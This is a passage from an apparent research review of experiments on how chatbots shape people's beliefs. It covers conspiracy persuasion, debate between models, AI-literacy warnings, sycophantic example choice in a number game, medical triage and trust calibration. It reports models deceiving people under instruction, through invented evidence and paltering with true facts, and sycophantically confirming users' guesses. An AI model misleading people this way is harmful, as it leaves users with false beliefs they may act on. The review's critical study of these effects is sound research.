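In the third experiment, the researchers still told GPT-4o which side to argue for but, as a safeguard, also told it not to lie or invent evidence. The share of false claims in conversations that promoted a theory dropped from 22.8% to 5.9%. GPT-4o could evidently identify many of its own false claims, so most of those in the second experiment were probably not accidental.

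The instruction cut the average rise in belief by more than half, from 11.9 points to 4.6. Roughly 4 points of that 7-point drop came from weaker arguments and 3 from conversations in which GPT-4o no longer argued for the theory. This split is approximate because those conversations weren't a random sample.

Instructing the model to be accurate made little difference to how well it argued against a theory. Belief fell by 11.0 points with the instruction and by 12.9 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. False claims therefore seem to have been useful mainly for defending false theories. This advantage for the truth came from limiting what the model could say, and it doesn't mean that listeners had become better at spotting falsehoods.

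Belief in the theories still rose, which Costello and colleagues attribute to *paltering*, or misleading people with true statements. To give an invented example, a model arguing for chemtrails could truthfully say that aircraft release silver iodide to make clouds produce rain, and that the US Army sprayed a chemical over American cities during the Cold War. If the model doesn't mention that the trails behind airliners are mostly ice, formed when water vapor in the exhaust freezes, the listener may take the two facts as evidence that the trails are part of a secret program.

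Conversations in the third experiment contained about 12 relevant, checkable claims on average. With a false-claim rate of 5.9%, the average conversation had fewer than one false claim. An earlier version of the paper reports that even among conversations with the most accurate claims, the models that promoted a theory raised belief by 8 to 13 points, depending on the experiment.

This is good evidence that a model can mislead people while saying mostly true things, but it doesn't prove that the true statements alone misled them. A single false claim may have convinced someone. The average also includes conversations in which the model argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, so it probably overstates how accurate the others were. A direct test would have people read only the true statements from a conversation, with or without the missing context, and then rate the theory.

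### Correcting the belief afterward

The debriefing, a written notice followed by a corrective conversation, also tested whether people would give up a belief that the model had just strengthened. In the first experiment, belief fell 19.2 points from its level after the misleading conversation, ending 5.8 points below its starting level. In the second, it fell 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

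The correction therefore more than reversed the average harm, but it left people less well informed than an honest conversation would have. People who talked only with a model that argued against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting belief in the first experiment and 12.9 points below it in the second. Being misled and then corrected lowered belief by less than half as much.

These corrections came under favorable conditions, within minutes and from a model that had the whole transcript. Someone who has talked with a misleading chatbot at home would usually get no such correction. The researchers didn't test the written notice separately from the conversation, so the notice alone may have produced much of the effect.

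### Newer models and what people would share

The fourth experiment had about 1,270 participants and tested four newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote the theory. Across the models they studied, Costello and colleagues found that arguments for true answers were not consistently more persuasive than arguments for false ones, so GPT-4o is not the only model that can strengthen false beliefs.

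GPT-5.2 usually refuses when someone asks it to spread a conspiracy theory, which makes it harder to misuse. But the refusals don't show that people would resist GPT-5.2 if it did argue for a falsehood. Someone who wants to mislead people could also use another developer's model, which may be less likely to refuse.

The model's arguments against a theory had a large effect on what participants would share about it in mock social media posts, while its arguments for a theory had little effect. Refusals explain only part of this difference.

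So a misleading model may do more damage to private beliefs than to public discussion. People may hesitate to post a theory that they now find somewhat more plausible because they could look foolish if it is wrong. That caution would limit how far a false belief spreads, but the person who holds it might still act on it when deciding whether to get a vaccine or how to vote. But a mock post has no audience, and people may behave differently when friends who share the theory are watching.

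### Hearing both sides

Each listener in these experiments heard only one side of a question. Some AI safety researchers have proposed having two models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, hoping that each will expose the other's errors. Whether this helps depends on the truth advantage. If true and false arguments are equally convincing, they will tend to cancel out and leave the judge's beliefs roughly unchanged.

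Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no benefit from debate in *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a large benefit in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their human judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, while two models with access to the stories argued for opposite answers. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor the arguments.

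Part of that gain came from information, because the debaters could quote the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Someone who asks a model about a medical treatment or a historical event usually can't check the evidence this way, and the model can invent a source, as Claude did for Luther. In the later experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading arguments for both answers did not clearly help people answer correctly, and it made their stated probabilities less accurate. These results suggest that hearing both sides helps when judges can verify the evidence and may otherwise confuse them.

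### Warning people beforehand

Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning, which costs much less than a second model, in two experiments with 3,208 Americans (*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*). Before talking with a model that tried to change their political views, some participants read a short text saying that language models make mistakes, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side.

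In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. The researchers combined their answers to several questions, including which of two charities should receive $100, into a score out of 100. The warning reduced the model's influence on this score by 1.8 points. In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political topics with Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced attitude change by 3.2 points, just short of statistical significance. Also telling people which side the model would argue for reduced attitude change by 3.5 points in total, not clearly more than the general warning alone.

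Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 59%. That figure combines percentage reductions calculated separately for each topic and type of argument. When they combined the results in points instead, the warning reduced attitude change by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average change without a warning.

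Some of the 8.4 points may come from regression to the mean rather than persuasion, because the models argued against people's initial views except when those views were near the middle. This makes the effect of persuasion harder to estimate, but the comparison between people who did and didn't get a warning is still fair.

The warning had no clear effect on people's general trust in AI. It may be less effective against conversations full of specific evidence. In *Just the Facts*, warning people that an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory did not clearly change how much their belief fell.

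Orchinik and Rand measured political attitudes, which have no answer key, so their results don't show whether warnings make people more accurate. If a warning reduces the influence of good and bad advice equally, its value depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a warning had halved both of Claude's effects in the quiz. The harm from a model that is right 30% of the time would fall from 6.9 points to about 3.5, but the benefit from a model that is right 90% of the time would also fall, from 9.5 points to about 4.7.

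A useful warning would make people reject more of the model's wrong answers without making them reject as many more of its right ones. Researchers could test this by repeating the quiz and randomly assigning who sees the warning and which side the model argues for. If accuracy rose where the model was misleading and stayed the same where it was truthful, the warning would have improved people's judgment. If accuracy fell as much where the model was truthful as it rose where the model was misleading, the warning would only have made people harder to persuade.

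## Testing ordinary use for finding information

An experiment on ordinary use tests a chatbot roughly as people normally use it to look things up. Participants choose what to ask and when to stop, and the chatbot answers with its usual errors and tendencies, without instructions to argue for a particular answer. Researchers control little beyond who gets to use it.

Effects are harder to detect in ordinary use because people choose what to ask about. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, each conversation was about the question on the screen, but someone who spends ten minutes asking about immigration may never come across the facts in the test. Suppose the test has eight true statements, the conversation covers two of them, and agreement rises only for those two, by half a point each. The average rise across all eight is 0.125 points. A small average effect could therefore mean that the chatbot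 explained things badly or that people asked about something else.

Wrong answers are also harder to explain. The chatbot may have made a mistake, or people may have left out necessary information or ignored good advice. To investigate, researchers can give the same questions to the model alone and read the transcripts of people's conversations with it.

### Chatbots and search engines on political topics

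Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the general election of July 2024. About 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about current affairs or politics in the run-up to the vote. (When the survey asked which sources people had used to follow politics, only 9% named chatbots, so the estimate depends on the wording.)

The team then ran randomized trials with 2,858 other people. In the main comparison, 584 people used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral) and 563 used a search engine. Everyone rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on the seven-point agreement scale, researched two of the four topics, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as controls, because ratings can drift when people see the same statements twice.

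Both groups became better at telling true statements from false ones. The paper's chart of the results gives these changes in average agreement:

| | Chatbot | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| False statements | −0.18 | −0.10 |

Chatbots seem to do better in these figures, but it's unclear from the chart whether the figures subtract the changes on topics that people didn't research. The main statistical analysis, which does subtract them, estimates how much research widened the gap between ratings of true and false statements, measured in log-odds. The gap grew by 0.26 on average (plausible range 0.19 to 0.32). It grew by 0.02 more with a chatbot than with a search engine (plausible range 0.09 less to 0.13 more). Results were similar for all three models. Chatbot users spent 17.9 minutes on their two topics, slightly less than the 19.8 minutes search users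 spent.

Further trials with 1,711 people tested different instructions for GPT-4o. One version was told to persuade the user of a randomly chosen set of political opinions. Another was given a list of the user's own beliefs and told to be "as sycophantic as possible". People who talked with these versions learned about as much as those who talked with ordinary GPT-4o (a difference of 0.03, with a plausible range of −0.06 to 0.12).

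This is a weak test of whether such instructions can mislead people. The persuasive version was allowed to use only true information. The sycophantic version was apparently given a list of the user's opinions, not their answers to the factual statements. The list might show, for example, that someone wanted less immigration, but not that they wrongly believed most migrants struggle to speak English, so the model could please them with accurate figures.

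### What "as effective as search" means

The best estimate of the difference in political knowledge gained from chatbots and internet search is close to zero, but the range around it is wide. If the average gain was 0.26, people may have learned anywhere from about 30% less with a chatbot than with a search engine to two-thirds more. However, the paper's title describes chatbots as increasing political knowledge "as effectively as" internet search, and the UK AI Security Institute's public summary, *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, describes the gains as "almost exactly" equal.

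Before the analysis, the researchers decided to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible. To show that the two tools were equivalent, the whole plausible range for the difference would have to fall inside that zone. The range extends past both ends of it, which the researchers mistakenly present as support for equivalence. Even if the true difference were zero, the trial would have needed roughly 5,500 people, about five times as many as it had, to show equivalence by this standard.

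Some of the statements also have doubtful labels. One statement labeled true is that renewables already provide 50% of UK energy. They provide about half of the country's electricity but a much smaller share of its total energy, which includes fuel for cars and gas for heating. One statement labeled false is that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates in some countries. Some scientists have claimed this, whether or not they were right. Someone who learned the facts about either statement would lose points. The same labels applied to both groups, so they probably made both groups' gains look smaller rather than favoring one tool.

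Journalists, researchers and government agencies have written a great deal about immigration and climate change, so both a model and a search engine have plenty to draw on. The findings may not carry over to a local planning dispute or yesterday's news. Luettgau and colleagues also note that they excluded models with a reputation for political bias, and that their chatbots were not the newest kind, which can usually search the web. Many search engines now put an AI-written summary above the results.

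The trials are good evidence that the chatbots of 2024 did not leave people worse informed about these topics than before. They also make it unlikely that chatbots were far worse than search, but they can't rule out a moderate difference between the two in either direction.

### When a chatbot picks examples that fit the user's guess

In the political trials, people could ask neutral questions. Someone with a hunch may instead tell the chatbot what they think and ask for more information. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studied the effects of this with a number game based on a 1960 experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason.

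The 557 participants had to work out a rule for sequences of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. They told the chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, what they thought the rule was and how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them another sequence that obeyed the rule, and they guessed again. After a third sequence, they made a final guess. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but 2-4-6 suggests something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two.

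The researchers randomly varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. If someone had guessed "goes up by two", a chatbot instructed to confirm guesses might show 8-10-12, while one instructed to contradict them might show 2-8-14. A third version used random even numbers from a prepared list, regardless of the guess. A fourth had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
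|---|---|---|
| At random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

With ordinary GPT-5.1, about 94% of people ended up with the wrong rule, yet their average confidence rose. In a fifth group, the chatbot praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% found the rule. Flattery therefore doesn't seem to explain the low success rate with ordinary GPT-5.1, which Batista and Griffiths attribute to the examples.

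A smaller version of the game shows how true examples can mislead. Suppose it uses three different even numbers from 2 to 10, and a player is considering two rules. Under the narrow rule, each number is two more than the last, which allows only 2-4-6, 4-6-8 and 6-8-10. Under the broad rule, any three of the numbers are allowed in any order, which gives 60 sequences. The broad rule is correct. The player thinks each rule has a 50% chance of being correct and guesses the narrow one, and the chatbot replies with 4-6-8.

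1. The player assumes that the chatbot picked at random from the sequences that the real rule allows. On that assumption, the chance of seeing 4-6-8 was 1 in 3 under the narrow rule and 1 in 60 under the broad one. It was 20 times as likely under the narrow rule, so the player's belief in that rule should rise from 50% to 20/21, or about 95%.
2. In fact, the chatbot picked a sequence to fit the player's guess. It would have chosen among the same three sequences whichever rule was correct, so the chance of seeing 4-6-8 was 1 in 3 either way. The example contains no information about which rule is right, and the player's belief should have stayed at 50%.
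3. If the chatbot had picked at random from all 60 sequences, 57 of them would have broken the narrow rule. The player would have had a 95% chance of discovering the mistake immediately.

Nothing in the chatbot's output is false, and the player reasoned correctly, but from a mistaken assumption about where the example came from. The same thing could happen to someone who asks a chatbot for examples of a diet working and assumes the list is a fair sample.

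Players who start with the right guess also become surer of it. Suppose half of the players guess the broad rule, and the chatbot gives each of them one of its 60 sequences. In 95% of cases the sequence rules out the narrow rule, and in the other 5% it happens to fit it. The average belief in the narrow rule across all players is then

½ × 95.2% + ½ × 5% × 95.2% = 50%

This is the same as before the chatbot replied. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that a chatbot sampling from people's guesses brings ideal reasoners no closer to the truth on average. Accuracy can still get worse on other measures. In this example, the average Brier score rises from 0.25 to 0.48 because half the players are now nearly certain of the wrong rule.

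The experiment supports this account, but some comparisons provide stronger evidence than others. The gap between random sequences and ordinary GPT-5.1 is far too large to be chance. Uneven dropout doesn't explain it either. About 16% of people in the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, but if that 16% had also failed to find the rule, the random group's success rate would still be about 25%. The researchers had also predicted a difference between confirming and contradicting people's guesses, but the difference they found could be due to chance.

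Batista and Griffiths also describe ordinary GPT-5.1 as indistinguishable from the version that confirmed guesses. Their test treated two success rates as equivalent if they were less than 11.9 points apart, which is twice the ordinary version's success rate. With only about 100 people in each group, the experiment can't show that the two versions had the same effect.

Lower confidence was not always an improvement either. In the group whose guesses the chatbot contradicted, confidence fell by 20.6 points overall but by only 15.8 among people who failed to find the rule. This implies that confidence fell by roughly 50 points among those who found it, even though they had the right answer.

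The game also makes the problem it studies more likely, because participants had to state a guess in every round and couldn't choose their own tests. Outside the experiment, a person could ask for a sequence that breaks their rule. Batista and Griffiths note that the task is abstract and has low stakes, so the effect might be weaker or stronger for beliefs people care about.

### Medical advice

Health questions offer a more practical test because doctors can agree on an answer beforehand. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants imagined having the symptoms, chose one of five courses of action from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the best course of action for each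 of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or went directly to a trusted website, often the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios without a human user.

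| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while talking with a person | Chose the right course of action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the group without an assigned model, which would mean about 47% of cases if the model users' rate was one third. Overall, participants chose the right course of action in about 43% of cases, with no clear difference between the groups.

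Much of the models' knowledge therefore never reached people's answers, partly because people didn't describe the whole problem. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and people added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. People also often left relevant conditions out of their answers even when a model had named them. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. 39% of the conditions on people's final lists were right, which is hardly better, so people had little success in picking out the good suggestions.

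The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care.

The gap between the models and their users may be smaller than these figures suggest. An answer counted as right if it included any relevant condition, with no penalty for wrong ones. This favors a model that produces a long list over a person who names one or two. Participants also worked from a written description of symptoms, while someone who really had a headache could answer follow-up questions that the description didn't cover. But neither point explains why the models' users named fewer relevant conditions than people who looked things up in their usual way.

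A model may fail to help for reasons other than poor communication. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the conversation. They showed 600 people in Germany a real patient's description of symptoms and asked whether the case called for emergency care, a doctor's appointment or self-care. The researchers had already entered the symptoms into ChatGPT and Ada, a symptom-assessment app. Participants then saw advice from one of the two and answered again.

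Accuracy hardly changed with ChatGPT's advice (54.8% to 54.2%) but rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada's. Ada had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%) by itself, so its advice closed about two-thirds of the gap between users' initial accuracy and the app's. People can evidently benefit from software when its advice is good and clear enough to act on. The trial took place in March 2024, so its result for ChatGPT is weak evidence about current models.

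Medical students in one trial benefited far more. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that students with access to a model gave the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. 85.3% of students with the model, and none without it, correctly diagnosed granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease that inflames blood vessels. The 68 students probably knew better than most people which details to give the model and how to judge its suggestions, and the low accuracy without a model left plenty of room for improvement.

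*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small pilot trial, found that access to a model made student teams neither faster nor more accurate in simulated emergencies. In three of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose a wrong answer, while the other teams' answers varied. Average accuracy can hide the risk that one error misleads everyone who consults the same model. People who make mistakes independently are less likely to all be wrong at once.

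Newer models may be more accurate, but their accuracy still depends on the question. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for consumers in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it without human users on 60 doctor-written cases, varying the details of each. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It would look safer in a trial with many moderately urgent cases than in one with mostly emergencies.

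A much larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, could show how people fare with a more recent model. It finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants, according to its registry entry. The trial compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, with the model alone, and with doctors. No results appear to be available yet.

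What people contribute to the conversation may matter outside medicine too. Furniturewala and colleagues had Llama 3.1 guide people through political questions without giving them the answers. When explanation made up more of the model's messages, people tended to gain more knowledge, but only to the extent that their own messages contained more signs of reasoning, such as words about causes or uncertainty. But people who write this way may learn more from any source.

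### Checking answers and a friendly tone

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether people catch a chatbot's mistakes when they can check its answers elsewhere. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. One question was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. The chatbot's first answer was either Colombia, which is correct, or Venezuela. Each person saw correct first answers to three questions, chosen at random, and incorrect ones to the other three. They could question the chatbot, search the web or use another AI tool.

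The researchers had planned to use questions that models had got wrong in an existing collection, but newer models could answer most of them, so they wrote five new questions about details that chatbots still got wrong. They produced both the correct and the incorrect answers by asking GPT-4.1 repeatedly, so the errors were ones the model could make without anyone telling it to mislead.

A correct first answer from the chatbot made people's odds of being right nearly eight times as high as an incorrect one did. For example, if 30% of people were right after an incorrect answer, about 77% would be right after a correct one. People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects largely canceled out.

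Whether people checked depended much more on the person than on the question. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Visiting more of these websites was not linked to accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the wrong answer, so someone who checked "Venezuela" could easily find a page that seemed to confirm it. Consulting other AI tools was linked to higher accuracy, but people chose whether to do so, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

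The researchers also randomly gave half of the participants a warmer chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. These participants had about twice the odds of choosing the chatbot's answer when it was wrong, but they were not clearly less accurate. Each question had four options, so the warm tone may have moved some people from one wrong answer to another, which would not reduce their accuracy. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate loss of accuracy.

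*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar at Penn State, studied conversational style in a chatbot that was always wrong. The researchers told 477 people they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person chose one question from a list and received misinformation in a more or less conversational style. Some of it was extreme, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers also varied whether people saw a warning icon, had to click a button to check the answer, could choose to click it, or had no way to check.

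*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State news article, reports that people trusted the more conversational assistant more, even though its information was false. The warning icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button to check the information, which nearly half did when given the choice. People who choose to check may already be more skeptical, so the group that had to click provides better evidence that checking itself reduces trust.

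The study mainly measured trust in the assistant and how credible people found its information. Credibility ratings are related to belief, but the study did not measure how likely people thought a claim was before and after reading the answer. Someone could find the ginger answer slightly more credible in a chatty style and still be sure it was false. The study therefore shows that style can affect trust in a wrong answer, but not how many people came away with a false belief. Because every answer was false, it also can't show whether the button made people better at telling true answers from false ones or just more doubtful.

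### Why the results differ

These experiments found gains, losses and no change at all. A simple calculation helps explain how that can happen. Suppose people start out right with probability *u*, and the model is right with probability *p* when it answers independently. In a share *s* of conversations it follows the user's lead instead and supports whatever they already think. If people adopt the model's answer with probability *f*, whether or not it is right, their accuracy changes by

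*f* × (1 − *s*) × (*p* − *u*)

If people start out right 50% of the time, the model alone is right 80% of the time, and people adopt 70% of its answers, their accuracy rises by 21 percentage points when the model never follows their lead and by 10.5 points when it does so half the time. If the model always follows their lead, their accuracy doesn't change, though they may become more confident. When the model alone is less accurate than people are at the start, it makes them less accurate, and following their lead limits the damage.

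In the number game, ordinary GPT-5.1 behaved much like a model with a high *s*. It chose examples that suited people's guesses, and they made little progress. The Penn State researchers set *p* to zero, so anyone who was right beforehand could only lose accuracy by believing the assistant. Yazan and colleagues set the accuracy of the first answers at 50%, so their study doesn't measure how often GPT-4.1 is right on the questions people usually ask.

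In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, *p* was high when the model received the whole scenario but lower when the model had to rely on what people told it. Testing a model alone therefore gives the wrong value of *p* for ordinary use. People also accepted too few of the model's good suggestions. In the political trials, *p* was probably fairly high and people could ask about facts without stating a guess, which would explain why they learned something. But Luettgau and colleagues did not report how often the chatbots' answers were accurate, so this explanation is untested.

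The formula is pessimistic in assuming that people accept right and wrong answers equally often. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, participants accepted right answers more often. The formula also treats *s* as fixed, although a model may follow some users more than others.

Researchers could estimate *s* from the transcripts of an ordinary trial. They would send each participant's first message to the model twice, once as written and once without the participant's guess, and check both replies against the answer key. If the model is right 90% of the time without the guess but only 60% of the time when the message includes a wrong guess, it is less likely to give the right answer to the people who most need it.

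## Measuring beliefs over repeated use and after a delay

Most experiments so far have measured beliefs within minutes of a single conversation. But people return to the same chatbot for months, and they may act on an answer long after they read it. Studying the effects of repeated use and delay involves three questions, each of which needs its own experimental design.

| Question | What researchers vary at random | What they measure |
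|---|---|---|
| Does a changed belief last? | Whether people discuss the belief with a model | The same belief, weeks later |
| Do people learn when to trust a model? | How often the model is right | How often people follow it in later conversations |
| Do people judge better or worse without it? | Whether people have access to a model | Accuracy on new questions, without the model |

Someone can remember for months that a particular photo was misleading and still be fooled by the next one, so a good result on remembering corrections doesn't guarantee a good result on judging new photos.

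### Planning a delayed measurement

The length of the delay matters because effects fade at different rates. The 2024 conspiracy study found no fading after two months, while about half the effect on antisemitic theories had faded after five weeks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had people discuss social media with a chatbot that either favored it or gave a balanced account. The favorable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. Researchers can also test people twice. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested students right after they studied a topic with or without AI, and again a week later, to distinguish what they never learned from what they forgot.

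Researchers can ask people about the same claims again to learn whether a belief has lasted, and about new claims to learn whether people can judge for themselves. New claims may be harder than the original ones, so researchers should give each claim to some people early in the study and to others late.

Asking people the same question twice can also change their answers. Someone who remembers rating a claim at 30 right after the conversation may repeat that number to be consistent, which makes the change look more durable than it is. A control group doesn't fully solve this, because its members have no changed answer to repeat. Researchers can check for this effect by skipping the immediate test for a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves' later answers.

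Finally, some people won't come back. Suppose that belief in a false claim fell by 20 points among the 70% who returned. If everyone missing has gone back to their original belief, the average fall is

0.70 × 20 + 0.30 × 0 = 14 points

This estimate is cautious, but the true fall could be smaller. If the missing people had become 20 points more convinced of the claim, the average fall would be only 8 points. Return rates are often higher than 70% when the interval is short. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested ways of protecting American voters against false election claims, and 4,385 of 5,432 participants (81%) took a second survey within about three weeks.

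When one group loses more people than another, assuming that the missing people didn't change can create a difference between the groups where none existed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked 625 ChatGPT users from AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. In a survey two weeks after the trial, 76% of the two-week group responded, compared with 66% of the one-day group. If the respondents in both groups showed the same average fall of 20 points, counting everyone else as unchanged would shrink it to about 15 points in the two-week group and about 13 in the one-day group.

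### Whether people learn when to trust a model

The student experiment with the sourdough question was the first of four by Jones and colleagues, published in November 2026. In each experiment, people discussed five questions with an advisor, one per conversation. In the first four conversations, the advisor argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the last, it always argued against the person's answer. Comparing how often people in each group gave in on the last question shows how much the advisor's record affected their trust.

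Experiment 1 had 123 students and Experiment 2 had 128. The only planned difference was that students in Experiment 1 saw the correct answer after each conversation, while those in Experiment 2 got no feedback. The table shows how often students adopted the model's answer in the last conversation.

| Experiment and last question | Feedback | Advisor had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
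|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. Student was unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. Student was sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. Student was sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4. Adult was sure, and right about half the time | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

Students who received feedback did learn. In Experiment 1, when the advisor that was never right disagreed with them, it persuaded them 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. Its success rate rose to 61% in the last conversation, but this doesn't mean students trusted it again. They were 91% confident on average in their answers to the first four questions and only 21% confident on the last, where about 40% might have switched by chance. Even so, most students adopted the answer of an advisor they knew had been wrong four times in a row.

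Without feedback, students treated the advisor that had always been wrong just like the one that had always been right. Because Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, they might have attracted different kinds of students. Experiment 3 ruled this out by randomly deciding which of its 420 students got feedback. Again, only those with feedback followed the reliable advisor more often. (Without feedback, the difference between 48% and 38% could be due to chance.)

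In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the advisor that was always right persuaded students in 83% of disagreements, and the one that was always wrong did so in 53%. Students therefore rejected many false answers, but doing so didn't make them more suspicious of the advisor's next answer. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not confident enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

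Trust started high and fell when people learned of errors, although the researchers had expected it to build up over the conversations. Similarly, people followed Claude less often as the quiz by Liu and colleagues went on. In Experiment 4, which used GPT-5, the model persuaded people in 83% of the first conversations in which they disagreed. After four correct answers in a row, this rose only to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

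### What happened to accuracy

Average accuracy in these experiments depends heavily on how often the researchers made the advisor tell the truth. In Experiment 1, accuracy rose from 50% to 58% on the first four questions and fell from 51% to 47% on the last. In Experiment 4, it rose from 50% to 69% on the first four and from 50% to 61% on the last. Experiment 4 had no advisor that was always wrong, so people heard more good advice.

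Experiment 3 is easier to interpret because every student started with the right answer to the last question and the advisor always argued for the wrong one. Across all students, including those who got only a one-line hint, accuracy on that question fell from 100% to 71%. Among those who had conversations and feedback, 79% stayed right if the advisor had always been wrong before, but only 33% did if it had always been right. The students who had learned to trust a reliable advisor were misled most often. Their trust was reasonable after four correct answers, but a track record protects people only if the advisor keeps behaving as it did before.

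These experiments don't show how long the errors lasted, because Jones and colleagues recorded answers immediately after the conversations. Each participant had all five conversations in one session, and conversations in Experiment 1 averaged 1.2 minutes. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers.

### Static hints and human advisors

People might trust a chatbot because of its explanations and manner or simply because of its record. To separate these possibilities, Jones and colleagues gave some students in Experiment 3 a single line labeling one answer as correct, with no reasons. These hints persuaded 17% of students on the last question, compared with 42% for conversations. Among students who got feedback, hints persuaded 25% when the source had always been right and 6% when it had always been wrong.

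A good record therefore helped even without a conversation. Whether it helped conversations more depends on the scale. The gap in success rates between the reliable and unreliable source was 46 percentage points for conversations and 19 for hints. But a good record multiplied the odds of success by about 8 for conversations and 5 for hints, and the researchers' main test found no clear difference between the two. These results fit the simple explanation that people keep a rough count of how often a source has been right.

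Human advisors benefited much less from a good record. In Experiment 4, some participants played the advisor, with the same instructions as GPT-5. On the last question, people followed human advisors who had always been right 51% of the time and those who had been right half the time 45% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. One likely reason is that human advisors gave worse explanations, which may have earned them less trust even when their answers were right. They made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they argued for the truth, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

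Assignment to a human partner or GPT-5 wasn't fully random, because people who couldn't be matched with a human within three minutes talked with GPT-5 instead. These people made up almost half of the GPT-5 group, but leaving them out didn't change the main results.

### Why pooled figures differ from single experiments

The paper's summary reports success rates of 67% for reliable advisors and 21% for unreliable ones when people got feedback. These rates come only from Experiment 3, where students were sure of their answers. For the unsure students in Experiment 1, the rates were 95% and 61%. The summary also reports success rates of 83% for GPT-5 and 65% for human advisors. Those figures cover all five conversations, including ones in which the advisor agreed with the person from the start. In the last conversations, where the advisor always disagreed, the rates work out at about 71% and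 48%.

The same problem affects the truth advantage. In 677 first and last conversations across the four experiments in which the model disagreed with the person, models persuaded people 81% of the time when they argued for the truth and 71% when they argued for a falsehood. In the first conversations alone, the rates were 82% and 60%. In the last ones, they were 81% and 78%, a difference that could be due to chance, and in Experiment 1 false answers were slightly more persuasive.

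People's initial confidence explains much of the variation. Jones and colleagues estimate that the truth advantage was about 1 percentage point when people were 50% confident in their answer and 17 points when they were 90% confident. Confident people were much harder to persuade than less confident people when their answer was right, but only slightly harder when it was wrong. The pooled advantage of 10 points averages over these differences, so a different mix of questions would have produced a different figure. People probably turn to chatbots mostly when they are unsure, and the advantage was smallest then.

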